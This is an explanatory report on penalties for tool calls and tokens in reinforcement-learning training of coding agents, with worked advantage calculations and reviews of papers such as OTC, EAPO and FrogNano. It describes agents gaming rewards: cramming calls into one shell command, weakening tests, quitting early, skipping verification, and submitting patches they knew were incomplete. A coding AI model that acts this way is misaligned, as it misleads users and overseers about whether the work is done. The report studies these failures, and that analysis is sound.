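# Rewarding coding agents for efficient tool use in reinforcement learning, and how such rewards can distort behaviour

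## How reinforcement learning can reward a coding agent for efficiency

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to search, open and edit files and to run commands. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, depends mainly on whether the code works. Several developers also subtract an *efficiency penalty* for the resources an attempt uses, so that if two attempts both fix a bug, the one that used fewer resources scores higher. The penalty's effect on the agent depends on which resources the developer counts, which attempts are penalised, and how the algorithm compares attempts.

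### The agent's loop

The agent works in a loop. The model writes a message, which may contain one or more *tool calls*, such as requests to read a file or run the tests. The *harness*, the software around the model, executes the calls and adds the results to the conversation, and the model writes its next message. A *turn* is one message together with the results of its calls. The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. A *run* (a "rollout" or "trajectory" in research papers) is the complete attempt, from the prompt to the final state of the project.

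Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents a small example of an agent fixing an authentication bug. The agent runs the tests in the first turn and sees three failures. It reads two files in the second turn, then edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third. In the fourth turn, it reports in plain text that all the tests pass. The the whole task takes four turns and five tool calls.

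Tool calls are *parallel* when they share a turn and none depends on another's result. An agent that knows the names of two files can request both at once. If it has to search for a file's name, it must wait for the result before opening the file, so in Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* the model issues dependent calls in separate turns.

### Why success alone leaves waste unpunished

If the reward depends only on the outcome, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it took 50 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. A coding agent that opens the same file four times gets the same reward as one that opens it once, provided the tests pass.

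Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning When Not to Act* that such rewards cause wasteful tool use. A model that always has tools available during training learns to call them by default, and their example is a small model that, after training, calls tools even for trivial questions. They call this tool abuse, by which they mean redundant calls when an approach that uses fewer resources would work about as well. However, their experiments cover mathematics and question answering, where a model can often do without tools, while a coding agent needs them to read the code.

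For coding, *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the better evidence. One of its comparison models earned reward for passing tests and for well-formed tool calls, with no penalty for effort. During training, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, rose from 53.6% to 58.2%. Its average number of turns rose from 79.6 to 113.5, while the number of tokens it wrote per run fell from about 47,400 to 29,400. Whether the agent appeared to become more efficient therefore depends on whether turns or tokens are measured.

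More turns do not necessarily mean more waste. After reinforcement learning, the coding agent in *SWE-Master* (2026) also drifted towards the top of its turn budget, with most runs taking around 120 to 140 turns, while the earlier version tended to submit sooner. But it ran commands and edited files more often, which the paper interprets as active debugging. Training can also shorten runs. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median run fell from 150 steps to 98 on one benchmark and from 102 to 78 on another. Those figures compare a base model with a model that went through a whole training recipe, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

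Benchmark scores don't measure waste, but developers care about it because it makes runs slower and more expensive. It also burdens users who supervise the agent. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, the company behind the SWE series of coding models, complain in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that heavy use of terminal commands forces the user to approve one every 10 to 20 seconds, over a long period they could have spent on other work. They also think that large-scale reinforcement learning introduced faults such as a high number of turns and sequential calls that could have run in parallel.

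### What a developer can charge for

An efficiency penalty needs a quantity to count, and the obvious candidates (tokens, tool calls, turns, time and money) do not move together.

Suppose an agent needs to read six files whose names it already knows. It can request them one at a time over six turns, or all in a single turn. Both approaches make six tool calls, so a penalty per call does not favour parallel requests. A penalty per turn does, because the sequential approach incurs it six times instead of once.

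Tokens complicate the picture. As GitHub's *The agent loop* explains, every pass through the loop is one call to the model, and the model receives the full conversation each time. Say the conversation stands at 20,000 tokens and each file adds 2,000. The six sequential requests then feed the model 20,000, 22,000, 24,000 tokens and so on up to 30,000, or 150,000 in all. The single turn feeds it 20,000. The tokens that the model itself *writes* may differ very little between the two, so a charge on written tokens would miss most of the saving. (The 150,000 also overstates the computing bill. Servers can keep their earlier work in a cache, as Baronio and colleagues do during training, and then process only what is new.)

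How long a run takes depends on the tools as well as the model. Each extra turn adds what Anthropic calls an extra round trip, and these vary greatly in length. When Cui and colleagues trained an agent to fix issues, an average turn took 5.60 seconds of model generation and 1.05 seconds of tool execution. When they trained one to write whole repositories, generation accounted for only about 705 of the 1,762 seconds that an average run spent interacting with its environment. In the second setting, a penalty on tokens would have poorly reflected the user's wait. Counting calls or turns can also miss long waits, because an agent can start a ten-minute test suite with one call in one turn, using a handful of tokens.

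The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the agent uses, the model's price for each kind of token, and any fees for outside services. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company behind the Cursor editor, compares models by median cost per task as well as by tokens, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model.

This report distinguishes three kinds of penalty. A *length penalty* is based on tokens, tool calls, turns or a mixture of them. Cursor's, for example, combines four kinds of tokens with the number of calls and turns. A *latency penalty* is based on the user's estimated waiting time, and a *cost penalty* on the price of the run.

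### Comparing runs in a group

A reward of 0.70 means nothing to the training algorithm until it has something to compare it with. In the common approach the agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each run. The difference is the run's *advantage*:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Training makes the behaviour in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Advantages within a group add up to zero, so raising one run's advantage lowers the combined advantage of the others by the same amount.

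Now suppose a successful run earns 1, a failed run earns 0, and each tool call subtracts 0.01. Of four runs at the same task, two succeed, with 10 and 30 calls, and two fail, with 5 and 40. Their rewards are 0.90, 0.70, −0.05 and −0.40, and the average is 0.2875. The table shows this group and two smaller ones. Its last column shows each advantage divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step that many developers add.

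| Group | Run | Reward | Advantage | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed group of four | success, 10 calls | 0.90 | +0.61 | +1.15 |
| | success, 30 calls | 0.70 | +0.41 | +0.78 |
| | failure, 5 calls | −0.05 | −0.34 | −0.63 |
| | failure, 40 calls | −0.40 | −0.69 | −1.29 |
| Two failures | failure, 5 calls | −0.05 | +0.175 | +1 |
| | failure, 40 calls | −0.40 | −0.175 | −1 |
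| One success, one failure | success, 10 calls | 0.90 | +0.65 | +1 |
| | failure, 40 calls | −0.40 | −0.65 | −1 |

In the mixed group, the reward has the effect a developer would want. Both successes keep a positive advantage, which is larger for the quicker one, and training discourages both failures.

As the agent improves, training can start to discourage runs that solve the task. If fourteen of sixteen runs succeed with 10 calls, one succeeds with 30 and one fails after 20, the average reward is about 0.82. The 30-call success earns 0.70, which is 0.12 below average, so training discourages it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same effect for length penalties in general. When nearly every run succeeds, a correct but longer-than-average one can end up with a negative advantage. This is what the developer wanted if the twenty extra calls were repeated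 searches, but perhaps not if they were tests.

### When every run fails

The two failures in the table are a worse case. Without the penalty, both runs would have a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the agent would learn nothing from the group. With the penalty, the run that gave up after 5 calls has an advantage of +0.175. Neither run shows how to solve the task, so training can only teach the agent to fail with fewer calls.

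Groups with no successful attempts are most common on hard tasks. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, 44% of its groups of sixteen attempts will contain no success (0.95 to the sixteenth power). On an easy task this almost never happens. The pressure to quit early therefore comes mostly from the hardest tasks, where it does the most damage because those tasks are the most likely to need long runs.

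One way to avoid this is a *success-gated penalty*, which applies only to runs that solved the task and so leaves both failures at 0. Cui and colleagues, who train on groups of sixteen runs, drop any issue-fixing group whose runs all pass or all fail, because it offers no comparison of outcomes, and return the task to the pool for another try. This would also keep the agent from learning to fail with less tool use, provided the filter checks test outcomes. A filter that checked for identical total rewards would keep a group of failed runs if their penalties differed.

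### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, in its standard form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The division puts easy and hard tasks on a common scale. However, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, not its size. The advantages of the two failures become +1 and −1, as do those of a success and a failure. For that update, giving up 35 calls sooner counts for as much as solving the task. This would still be true if the penalty were a hundred times smaller, or if the failures were one call apart.

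Larger groups reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. When a group contains both successes and failures, the gap between them accounts for most of the standard deviation, so differences in effort stay comparatively small. When every run has the same outcome, only effort varies, and dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as the gap between success and failure in a mixed group. Cursor left the division out of Composer 2's training for this reason.

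Lee and colleagues show that penalising the length of failed attempts can sharply reduce accuracy under this algorithm. They trained one small model on mathematics problems with eleven reward designs, using the same data, settings and group size of 16. With a reward for accuracy alone, the model scored 88.8% on a standard test after 1,000 steps and used 4,091 tokens per answer. With a length penalty on every answer, right or wrong, it still scored 86.8% at step 400, using 3,279 tokens. By step 1,200 its score had fallen to 68.0%, with answers of 561 tokens. When only correct answers could earn a brevity bonus, one run did better (84.4% and 2,255 tokens), but a second run from a different random start collapsed to 59.6%.

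The result is better supported than the paper's explanation, which attributes it to the division. Every configuration used the division, so the experiment does not isolate its effect. The paper also claims that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths of wrong answers converge, but the advantage is bounded. In a group of two, the divided advantage is exactly 1 whenever the rewards differ, and in a group of sixteen it cannot exceed the square root of 15, about 3.9. The paper presents a further sweep as proof that even a tiny penalty on wrong answers causes collapse, but the sweep is hard to interpret because the formula as printed penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. The experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems without tools, so whether large coding agents fail in the same way is conjecture.

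### Economy, reward hacking and habits that spread

If success earns a reward of 1, a penalty of 0.01 per call means that a call increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point. A final test run that catches a mistake once in 200 times raises it by at most half a point, so an agent that maximises this reward will skip the test, though a user who receives the faulty code might have preferred the extra call.

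On long tasks, the same penalty can make giving up more rewarding than succeeding. A success that took 120 calls earns −0.20, while an agent that gives up at once earns 0. The untrained model of Cui and colleagues averaged about 80 turns on SWE-bench Verified and succeeded 53.6% of the time. At roughly one call per turn, its average run would earn about −0.26, so on those figures the best policy would be to give up at once. Chen and colleagues object more generally that a uniform penalty on tool use may suppress useful calls on hard problems as well as needless ones on easy problems. Developers can make the penalty smaller or change its shape, but it will still trade success against calls at some rate.

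Training an agent with such a reward can have three outcomes. In the first, the agent becomes more efficient, as the developer intended. It reads six files in one turn, or stops searching for something it has already found, and solves as many tasks as before.

*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that the designer did not intend and would not accept. If each call carries a penalty, an agent could pack six file reads, an edit and a test run into one long shell command. This cuts the count from eight calls to one, but the work stays the same and the user finds it harder to follow. Rewards for other goals can be hacked too. Cui and colleagues reward their agent for each step that repairs a failing test, and they had to design the reward so that breaking working code and then repairing it would earn no net reward.

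The remaining possibility is that the model learns a habit that carries over to tasks where it does harm. Suppose the training tasks are mostly small fixes, on which a last test run rarely catches anything. Skipping it there is sensible, and the developer would approve. The same model then moves a payment system to a new database and skips the test run again. Inspecting the training runs wouldn't reveal a problem, because the harm appears only on other tasks. The tool abuse that Chen and colleagues describe also comes from a habit carrying over, but there the model uses tools too much. Calling tools helped it on training problems, and it keeps calling them when somebody asks for a trivial sum.

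### Deciding whether the penalty is to blame

If an agent trained with an efficiency penalty stops too early, the penalty is not necessarily the cause. The training tasks, the harness or a change of base model could produce the same behaviour. The proper test is an *ablation*, which compares training runs that differ only in whether one component, in this case the penalty, is present.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) repeats 30 steps of training on software tasks without one component of the reward, which targets behaviour such as repeating commands, and keeps all other settings the same. The agent trained without this component made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with it. It also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the base model, whereas the agent trained with the full reward repeated almost none. Thirty steps is a short training run, but the difference between the two agents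 can only be due to the missing component or chance.

Chance could well explain a difference between runs. In the two brevity-bonus runs of Lee and colleagues, the same reward gave 84.4% from one random start and 59.6% from another. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, guard against this by comparing runs that share a random seed. They remove a penalty on long messages, a penalty on tool errors, or both, and keep the tools and the reward for passing tests fixed. They measure success during training, so the comparison can show whether a penalty helps the agent solve tasks, but not what habits the penalty teaches.

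Shorter runs are weak evidence that a length penalty was at work, because other rewards can also shorten them. In another of Cui and colleagues' experiments, the full reward included credit for opening the relevant files and repairing tests. Removing that credit raised the average number of turns on SWE-bench Verified from 81.8 to 115.5 and lowered the score from 63.8% to 59.4%. The credit rewarded progress and put no general penalty on turns, although in both versions a run that passed its tests but hit the turn or context limit received a lower reward. Most of the reduction in turns therefore came from telling the agent sooner which actions had helped.

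Companies rarely publish ablations of their commercial models, so outsiders must usually compare successive versions, which often differ in several ways. Cognition built its SWE-1.6 preview on the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5, so a change of pre-trained model cannot explain the extra turns and sequential calls. But Baronio and colleagues also revised the training recipe, added many more training environments and gained access to about a hundred times the computing power. They believe large-scale reinforcement learning caused the faults. This is an informed inference, since they watched the training, but the comparison cannot show which of those changes was responsible.

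## Charging successful runs for tool calls and tokens: OTC and FrogNano

Academic papers usually describe their rewards in more detail than companies do, often with formulas and sometimes with ablations. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (April 2025), Wang, Qian and colleagues introduced an early penalty on tool calls that applies only to successful runs. Their method, OTC (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), rewards a model for reaching the right answer with as few calls as possible. They tested it on factual questions with a search engine and on competition mathematics with a Python interpreter, but not on work in code repositories.

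### How OTC scores a run

Wang and colleagues assume that each model needs some minimum number of calls to find the answer to a given question. A model that remembers the answer needs none, while a weaker one may need two searches. Nobody knows this number in advance, and OTC's two versions deal with that differently.

One version works with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that compares a run with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. It samples only one run per question at each step. With no other run to set a standard, this version charges for every call:

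$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of calls, and a smaller constant *c* makes the score fall faster. In the search experiments, *c* is 4, the maximum number of calls. A run with no searches scores 1, and runs with one, two, three and four searches score 0.87, 0.71, 0.59 and 0.50.

The version for GRPO has a group of runs to work with. It sets *n* to the fewest calls in any correct run on the same question, and keeps that record as training continues. If *n* is above zero, the published formula simplifies to

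$$r_{\text{tool}} = \sin\left(\frac{m\pi}{m + n}\right)$$

The score is 1 when a run uses exactly *n* calls, 0.87 when it uses twice as many and 0.71 when it uses three times as many. The model therefore loses no score for making two searches on a question that needs two. If *n* is zero, the cosine formula applies.

Both versions multiply the tool score by the reward for correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

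$$r = \alpha \cdot r_{\text{tool}} \cdot r_{\text{correct}}$$

The experiments set α to 1. Because the two terms are multiplied, a wrong answer earns 0 however few calls the model made. When Wang and colleagues added the terms instead, the model earned more by making fewer calls without answering correctly, which is the problem of quick failures from the previous section.

The protection weakens if the developer also rewards well-formed output, as many do. The tool score then multiplies a positive reward even when a well-formed answer is wrong, and in the PPO version that answer earns more the fewer calls it used. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable because a wrong answer should at least use few calls, but it brings back a small incentive to give a wrong answer quickly.

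Multiplication also doesn't stop the model from giving up accuracy to save calls. In the PPO version, the first search multiplies the reward by 0.87, so searching raises the expected reward only if it makes a right answer more than about 15% likelier in relative terms. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time from memory and 68% of the time after one search. It earns 0.60 on average without the search and 0.59 with it, so training favours guessing. The GRPO version can also favour guessing, because a single lucky answer without a search sets *n* to zero for that question, and every later search then lowers the reward. The paper's theoretical argument that OTC preserves accuracy applies to an ideal model that answers every question correctly, and such a model never has to trade accuracy for fewer calls.

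### Fewer searches, with mixed effects on accuracy

For search, Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and compared them with models trained with Search-R1, a similar method that rewards only correct answers. The table shows accuracy and average calls per question, first for Search-R1 and then for OTC. Natural Questions contains single factual questions, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages.

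| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions: accuracy | Calls | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| 3B, GRPO | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7B, PPO | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7B, GRPO | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |

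The paper's headline figure, a 68.3% cut in tool calls, comes from the 7B model with PPO on Natural Questions, where accuracy hardly changed. The 3B model with PPO lost almost five points of accuracy on the same questions. Its "tool productivity", a measure the paper introduces and defines as correct answers per tool call, still rose by 51%, so the measure cannot serve as a check on quality.

In mathematics, the 7B model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination stayed at 36.7% while its calls to the interpreter fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem. Its score on the 2025 examination fell from 26.7% to 23.3%. A 1.5B model's score fell from 23.3% to 20.0% on both examinations. Each examination has 30 problems, so each of these drops is one problem.

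In the search experiments, Wang and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the reward, telling the model to search only when it lacks knowledge and to make every search count. Some of the reduction in searches may come from the prompt. They did not change the mathematics prompt, so the mathematics comparison better isolates the effect of the reward, though it is also the smaller of the two.

The 7B model trained with PPO beat its baseline on all five sets of questions outside the training data. The 7B model trained with GRPO was less consistent. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, its searches fell from 2.52 to 0.94 per question and its accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%.

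In one of the paper's examples, the PPO model saved calls by writing a single, more informative query, and the GRPO model answered without searching. From such cases, Wang and colleagues conclude that minimising external calls develops a model's internal reasoning. A few examples are weak evidence for that, and the lesson would transfer poorly to coding, because a model that may remember who wrote a novel still has to open a private repository to learn what it contains.

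### Penalising extra calls mainly on easy questions

Chen and colleagues object to uniform penalties on tool use, citing OTC, because they worry that such penalties discourage exploration. Early in training, a model uses its tools badly, and if calls already lower its reward, it may learn to avoid tools before it has learned what they are good for. Hard questions pose a similar risk later in training. When only one or two runs in a group succeed, they contain the only evidence of how to solve the question, and a strong penalty weakens that evidence.

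Their alternative, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), first has the model attempt each question without tools. In every group of 16 runs, at least two have a prompt that forbids tools, and the training software blocks any call the model still tries to make. Ordinary training produces few runs without tools, so it gives little evidence of whether the model needed them.

EAPO then adjusts the penalty to the difficulty of the question, *d*, which is the share of runs in the group that failed:

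$$\tilde{R}_i = \left[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}\right] R_i$$

Here *R* is the ordinary reward, *c* is the run's number of calls, and the minimum is taken over the correct runs. With β at 1, as in the main experiments, take a correct run that made two calls more than necessary. If 14 of the 16 runs succeeded, it keeps 24% of its reward. If only two succeeded, it keeps 89%. (The formula as printed also shrinks the reward of −1 for a badly formatted run, so extra calls soften that punishment.)

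OTC's penalty is less uniform than the objection implies. The GRPO version doesn't penalise calls that every correct run has needed, and comparison within the group already makes the penalty milder on hard questions. Suppose the best run needed one call and another correct run used three, which earns 0.71 under OTC. If these are the only successes among 16 runs, the three-call run still has an advantage of +0.60, before any division by the standard deviation. If 14 runs succeed, and the other thirteen used one call, its advantage is −0.15. Under EAPO the two figures would be +0.77 and −0.58, so EAPO strengthens a difference that OTC already produces. The worry about exploration applies more strongly to penalties that also cover failed runs, because most exploratory runs on a hard question fail.

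The experiments cover nine benchmarks and three models. With the 7B model, EAPO averaged 51.6 on search questions, compared with 46.8 for ordinary GRPO, and made 2.08 searches per question instead of 2.87. In mathematics the score rose from 60.2 to 63.5, but the number of calls stayed about the same (0.96 and 0.99). The reported 18% average reduction in calls for this model therefore comes entirely from search.

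An ablation supports the claim that the penalty itself reduced the number of searches. When Chen and colleagues removed the reward adjustment, calls on HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and the score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. However, the ablation removes the whole adjustment at once, and they did not compare their method with OTC. The results therefore show that this penalty works better than no penalty, but they do not show that adjusting for difficulty works better than a uniform penalty. Chen and colleagues also note that their benchmarks consist mostly of hard problems, and that measuring needless tool use would require a set ranging from easy to hard.

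### A budget with some slack

OTC and EAPO both measure waste against the best run the model has produced. A developer who has a reference solution can measure against that instead. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) train models to operate 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a file system. Most of the tasks come with a reference sequence of calls, and part of the reward measures how many of those calls the model matched. This gives the model a reason to make as many calls as it can, since any of them might match.

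To counter this, they give each task a budget *B* and penalise only the calls beyond it:

$$B = n_{\text{ref}} + \lceil \beta\, n_{\text{ref}} \rceil, \qquad R_{\text{eff}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; n_{\text{calls}} - B)}{B}$$

With β at 0.5, a task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so the model can make two extra calls without penalty. Nine calls would exceed the budget by half. With α at 0.5, the penalty would then be −0.25, which lowers the total reward by about 0.04 because the penalty has a weight of 0.15.

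The penalty applies to any run that exceeds the budget, whether or not the run succeeds, but it still gives the model little reason to stop early. Failed runs with two and five calls are both within the budget of six, so neither is penalized, and a model that stops early misses the reward for the reference calls it didn't make.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4B model without the slack and, separately, without the penalty. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the model scored 29.0% with the full reward, 25.0% with no penalty, and 22.4% with a strict budget, where the penalty began at the first call beyond the reference. Here, a penalty without slack was worse than none. Slack also beat the strict budget on a benchmark of customer-service conversations (28.6% against 25.5%), though removing the penalty made almost no difference there. On a third benchmark the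 strict budget did slightly better.

These differences may not be reliable. The gap between slack and no slack was 6.6 points. When a different model wrote the training data, the same 4B model's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, and the paper describes that set of results as within noise.

A reference count of tool calls is hard to find for repository work. The patch that fixed a bug records which lines changed, but not how many files the engineer had to read to find them. A developer could estimate the count from successful runs, as OTC does, but the estimate would depend on how efficiently the model already used tools.

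### FrogNano: a penalty that grows with the logarithm of length

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, apply a success-gated penalty to repository work. FrogNano is a 4-billion-parameter coding agent from Microsoft Research Montréal. The team trained it on about 1,500 synthetic tasks in five rounds, generating new tasks before each round to match the model's current ability. For each update, the agent attempted 32 tasks eight times each.

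A run that finishes by itself and passes the tests earns

$$R = \begin{cases} 1, & n \le N \\ 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N), & n > N \end{cases}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens the model wrote, *N* is a free allowance and α sets the strength of the penalty. The count includes reasoning, replies and tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Reading a long file therefore costs the agent only the few tokens of the request.

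With *N* = 10,000 and α = 0.2, for example, a success that uses 10,000 tokens earns a reward of 1, one that uses 20,000 earns about 0.86, and one that uses 40,000 earns about 0.72. Each doubling lowers the reward by 0.14, so an additional token matters less in a longer run. A thousand more tokens lower it by about 0.01 at a length of 20,000 and by half that at 40,000.

This avoids the problem with the fixed penalty per call in the previous section, where a long success could get a lower reward than giving up immediately. With the illustrative values, a success would have to use about 1.5 million tokens for its reward to fall to that of a failure, and the model's context window in the last round held only 131,000. Cursor's Composer 2 also has a penalty that flattens with length, but it follows a different curve.

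Some runs leave a correct fix in the repository but reach a limit on context, turns, time or message length before the agent finishes. Kim and colleagues give these truncated successes a reward of 0.5. A successful run usually earns more if the agent also stops in time. With the illustrative values, a finished run earns more than 0.5 until it reaches about 122,000 tokens. The underlying model had serious trouble stopping in an earlier, more elaborate harness, where about 96% of its runs reached the turn limit, so the team built a simpler harness in which the agent finishes by sending a message without a tool call.

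### Why the filter uses raw rewards

FrogNano's training divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which can inflate small differences in effort. Suppose all eight runs at a task succeed, seven with 10,000 tokens and one with 11,000. With the illustrative values, the longer run gets a reward of 0.98 instead of 1. Its advantage after the division is about −2.6, the same as a single failure would get in a group with seven successes of equal length.

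Kim and colleagues prevent this by filtering groups by raw task reward, before subtracting the length penalty. The eight successes all have a raw reward of 1, so they discard the group even though its final rewards differ. The penalty then acts only in groups with mixed outcomes, where differences in effort have less influence.

FrogNano's task selection also makes it less common for the success-gated penalty to discourage a correct run. For the first four rounds, the team aimed for tasks that the current model solved about half the time, and for the fifth it lowered the target to at most half. Suppose four of eight runs succeed, using 10,000, 20,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens. Even the longest success has an advantage of about +0.7, compared with +1.3 for the shortest, so training encourages all four, and the shortest most. On an easier task with seven successes, six using 10,000 tokens and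 one using 40,000, the long success would get an advantage of −0.4, so training would discourage it even though it was correct.

### What happened to length and solve rate

The team introduced the penalty in the third round because the model's reasoning had been getting longer and long runs made further training expensive. The table shows how the model performed on SWE-bench Verified after each round, under identical settings.

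| Model | Solved | Tokens written per run | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 11,000 | 37.8 |
| Round 1 | 48.2% | 12,000 | 20.1 |
| Round 2 | 53.4% | 16,300 | 30.2 |
| Round 3 (penalty begins) | 58.3% | 13,200 | 33.7 |
| Round 4 | 58.6% | 14,700 | 43.4 |
| Round 5 | 61.6% | 19,300 | 62.9 |

In round 3 the agent solved more tasks with about 19% fewer tokens, but it did not take fewer steps, which the penalty doesn't count. Token use then rose, and by round 5 the agent wrote more than it had before the penalty, although the penalty was still in place. The team had meanwhile changed the tasks, and in round 5 it doubled the turn limit and the context window, so the growth does not show that the penalty had stopped working.

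The table is not an ablation either, because the tasks changed every round. Kim and colleagues provide better evidence in a plot comparing training with and without the penalty, which shows that the penalty holds down the number of tokens. They say it did not noticeably reduce performance, but give no solve rates for that comparison. The effect on length is therefore fairly well supported, while the claim that the penalty does not reduce accuracy rests mainly on their judgement.

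During round 3, calls per training run fell from 52.2 to 38.6, and the mix of tools changed as well. Shell commands fell from 82% of calls to 66%, while dedicated file reads and edits made up a larger share. The paper suggests that the penalty removed general shell activity and left more targeted work. Agents also run tests from the shell, so the drop in shell commands could partly reflect less testing. Over all five rounds of training, however, the share of benchmark runs that included some verification rose from 53.4% to 94.3%. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the penalty, but it rules out a general collapse of testing.

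The agent made few parallel calls after round 2, and their rate in the final model was 1.71%. The penalty began in round 3, but without an ablation, any link between it and the drop is conjecture. A penalty on written tokens gives the agent little reason to make parallel calls and no obvious reason to stop. Kim and colleagues count parallel calling among several useful behaviours that the model forgot between rounds.

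In a separate experiment, fine-tuning the final model on successful runs, with extra weight on those from round 2, brought back the habit of making parallel calls. Their rate rose to 17.7%, and the average number of steps fell from 53.5 to 36.6, while the solve rate fell from 61.5% to 59.6%. The token penalty had therefore missed a large possible saving in steps. (The paper gives conflicting step counts for the final model, 53.5 here and 62.9 in the table.)

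### Penalties that ignore the outcome

Ruan and colleagues penalise individual turns in both failed and successful runs. A message of more than 2,048 tokens can incur a penalty of up to 0.5, and a tool error incurs another 0.5, but they cap the total at 0.25 per turn, so a long message adds nothing to the penalty for a tool error. They subtract the penalty from the advantage of the tokens in that turn rather than from the whole run's reward. They exempt the last turn from the length penalty.

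This design gives the agent less incentive to quit than a penalty on total length would. A failed run with sixty short, error-free turns is penalised no more than a failed run with two. But each further turn risks an error, so an agent can still avoid some penalties by stopping early. In a successful run, a long message in which the agent worked out the cause of a bug gets less credit than the short ones around it. The penalty on errors could also discourage useful experiments, such as running a script to reproduce a crash, if the harness reports the crash as a tool error. The paper does not test for this.

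Its ablations of the two penalties, on models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, appear only as curves, with no number for what either penalty contributed. The paper reports that its full method beat a baseline with the same optimiser, but the two also differed in how they normalised advantages, estimated the expected outcome of a task and limited the size of updates. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that penalising failed runs is better or worse than sparing them.

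### What the tests leave out

Because the penalty applied only to successful runs, FrogNano had nothing to gain from failing quickly. Kim and colleagues attributed 90.8% of the final model's failures on SWE-bench Verified to faulty reasoning and 7% to stopping prematurely. But in the rare failures that came after about 80 steps, the agent had usually acknowledged that its patch was incomplete and submitted it anyway, often after judging the task too hard. It is unclear whether the penalty affected this behaviour without the same analysis of a model trained without the penalty.

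Success-gating offers no protection when the tests are weak, because any patch that passes them counts as a success. Suppose one run fixes only the case in the bug report and uses 10,000 tokens, while another fixes the underlying fault and uses 20,000. If the tests check only the reported case, both runs pass and would earn the same reward without the penalty. With the penalty, using the illustrative values, the narrow fix earns 1 and the thorough one 0.86.

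FrogNano's training tasks gave many opportunities for this. Kim and colleagues extracted the requirements from each problem statement and found that only 28.1% had at least one matching test in the first round, and 37.6% in the last. The danger is limited because the agent cannot see the tests that grade it, so it doesn't know which requirements it could safely ignore. But if the tests seldom catch omissions, training can still strengthen a general habit of doing less, such as leaving out rare cases. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

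Protecting the tests from tampering does not solve this problem, because an incomplete fix can pass the original tests. FrogNano attempted some form of reward hacking in around 2% to 3% of runs, most often by weakening a test, and the harness blocked these attempts, for example by overwriting the edited test files before grading. Choosing shorter runs did not improve accuracy either. When the team picked the shortest of three attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, 60.4% were correct, compared with 61.5% for a random pick. Kim and colleagues warn that a passing patch can be incorrect or insecure, and advise that a qualified developer review every patch and test it independently before merging it.

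## Composer 2: a length penalty that flattens as tasks grow longer

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and since 2025 it has trained its own models for that agent. It introduced the first of them in an October 2025 post, *Composer*. The post explains that response speed matters in interactive work, so Cursor gave the model incentives to choose tools efficiently and to make calls in parallel whenever possible. Cursor also trained the model to avoid unnecessary responses and claims without evidence. The post gives no formula for any of this.

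Discouraging unsupported claims partly offsets the pressure to make fewer tool calls. An agent has to run the tests before telling the user they pass, and search for callers before saying nothing else calls a function. If the reward only penalized calls, the agent would do better to skip the search and make the claim anyway. Cursor also found that the model picked up habits during training such as fixing linter errors and writing and running unit tests, all of which take extra calls. The incentives evidently allowed that work, although the post doesn't show how much more of it the model would have done without them.

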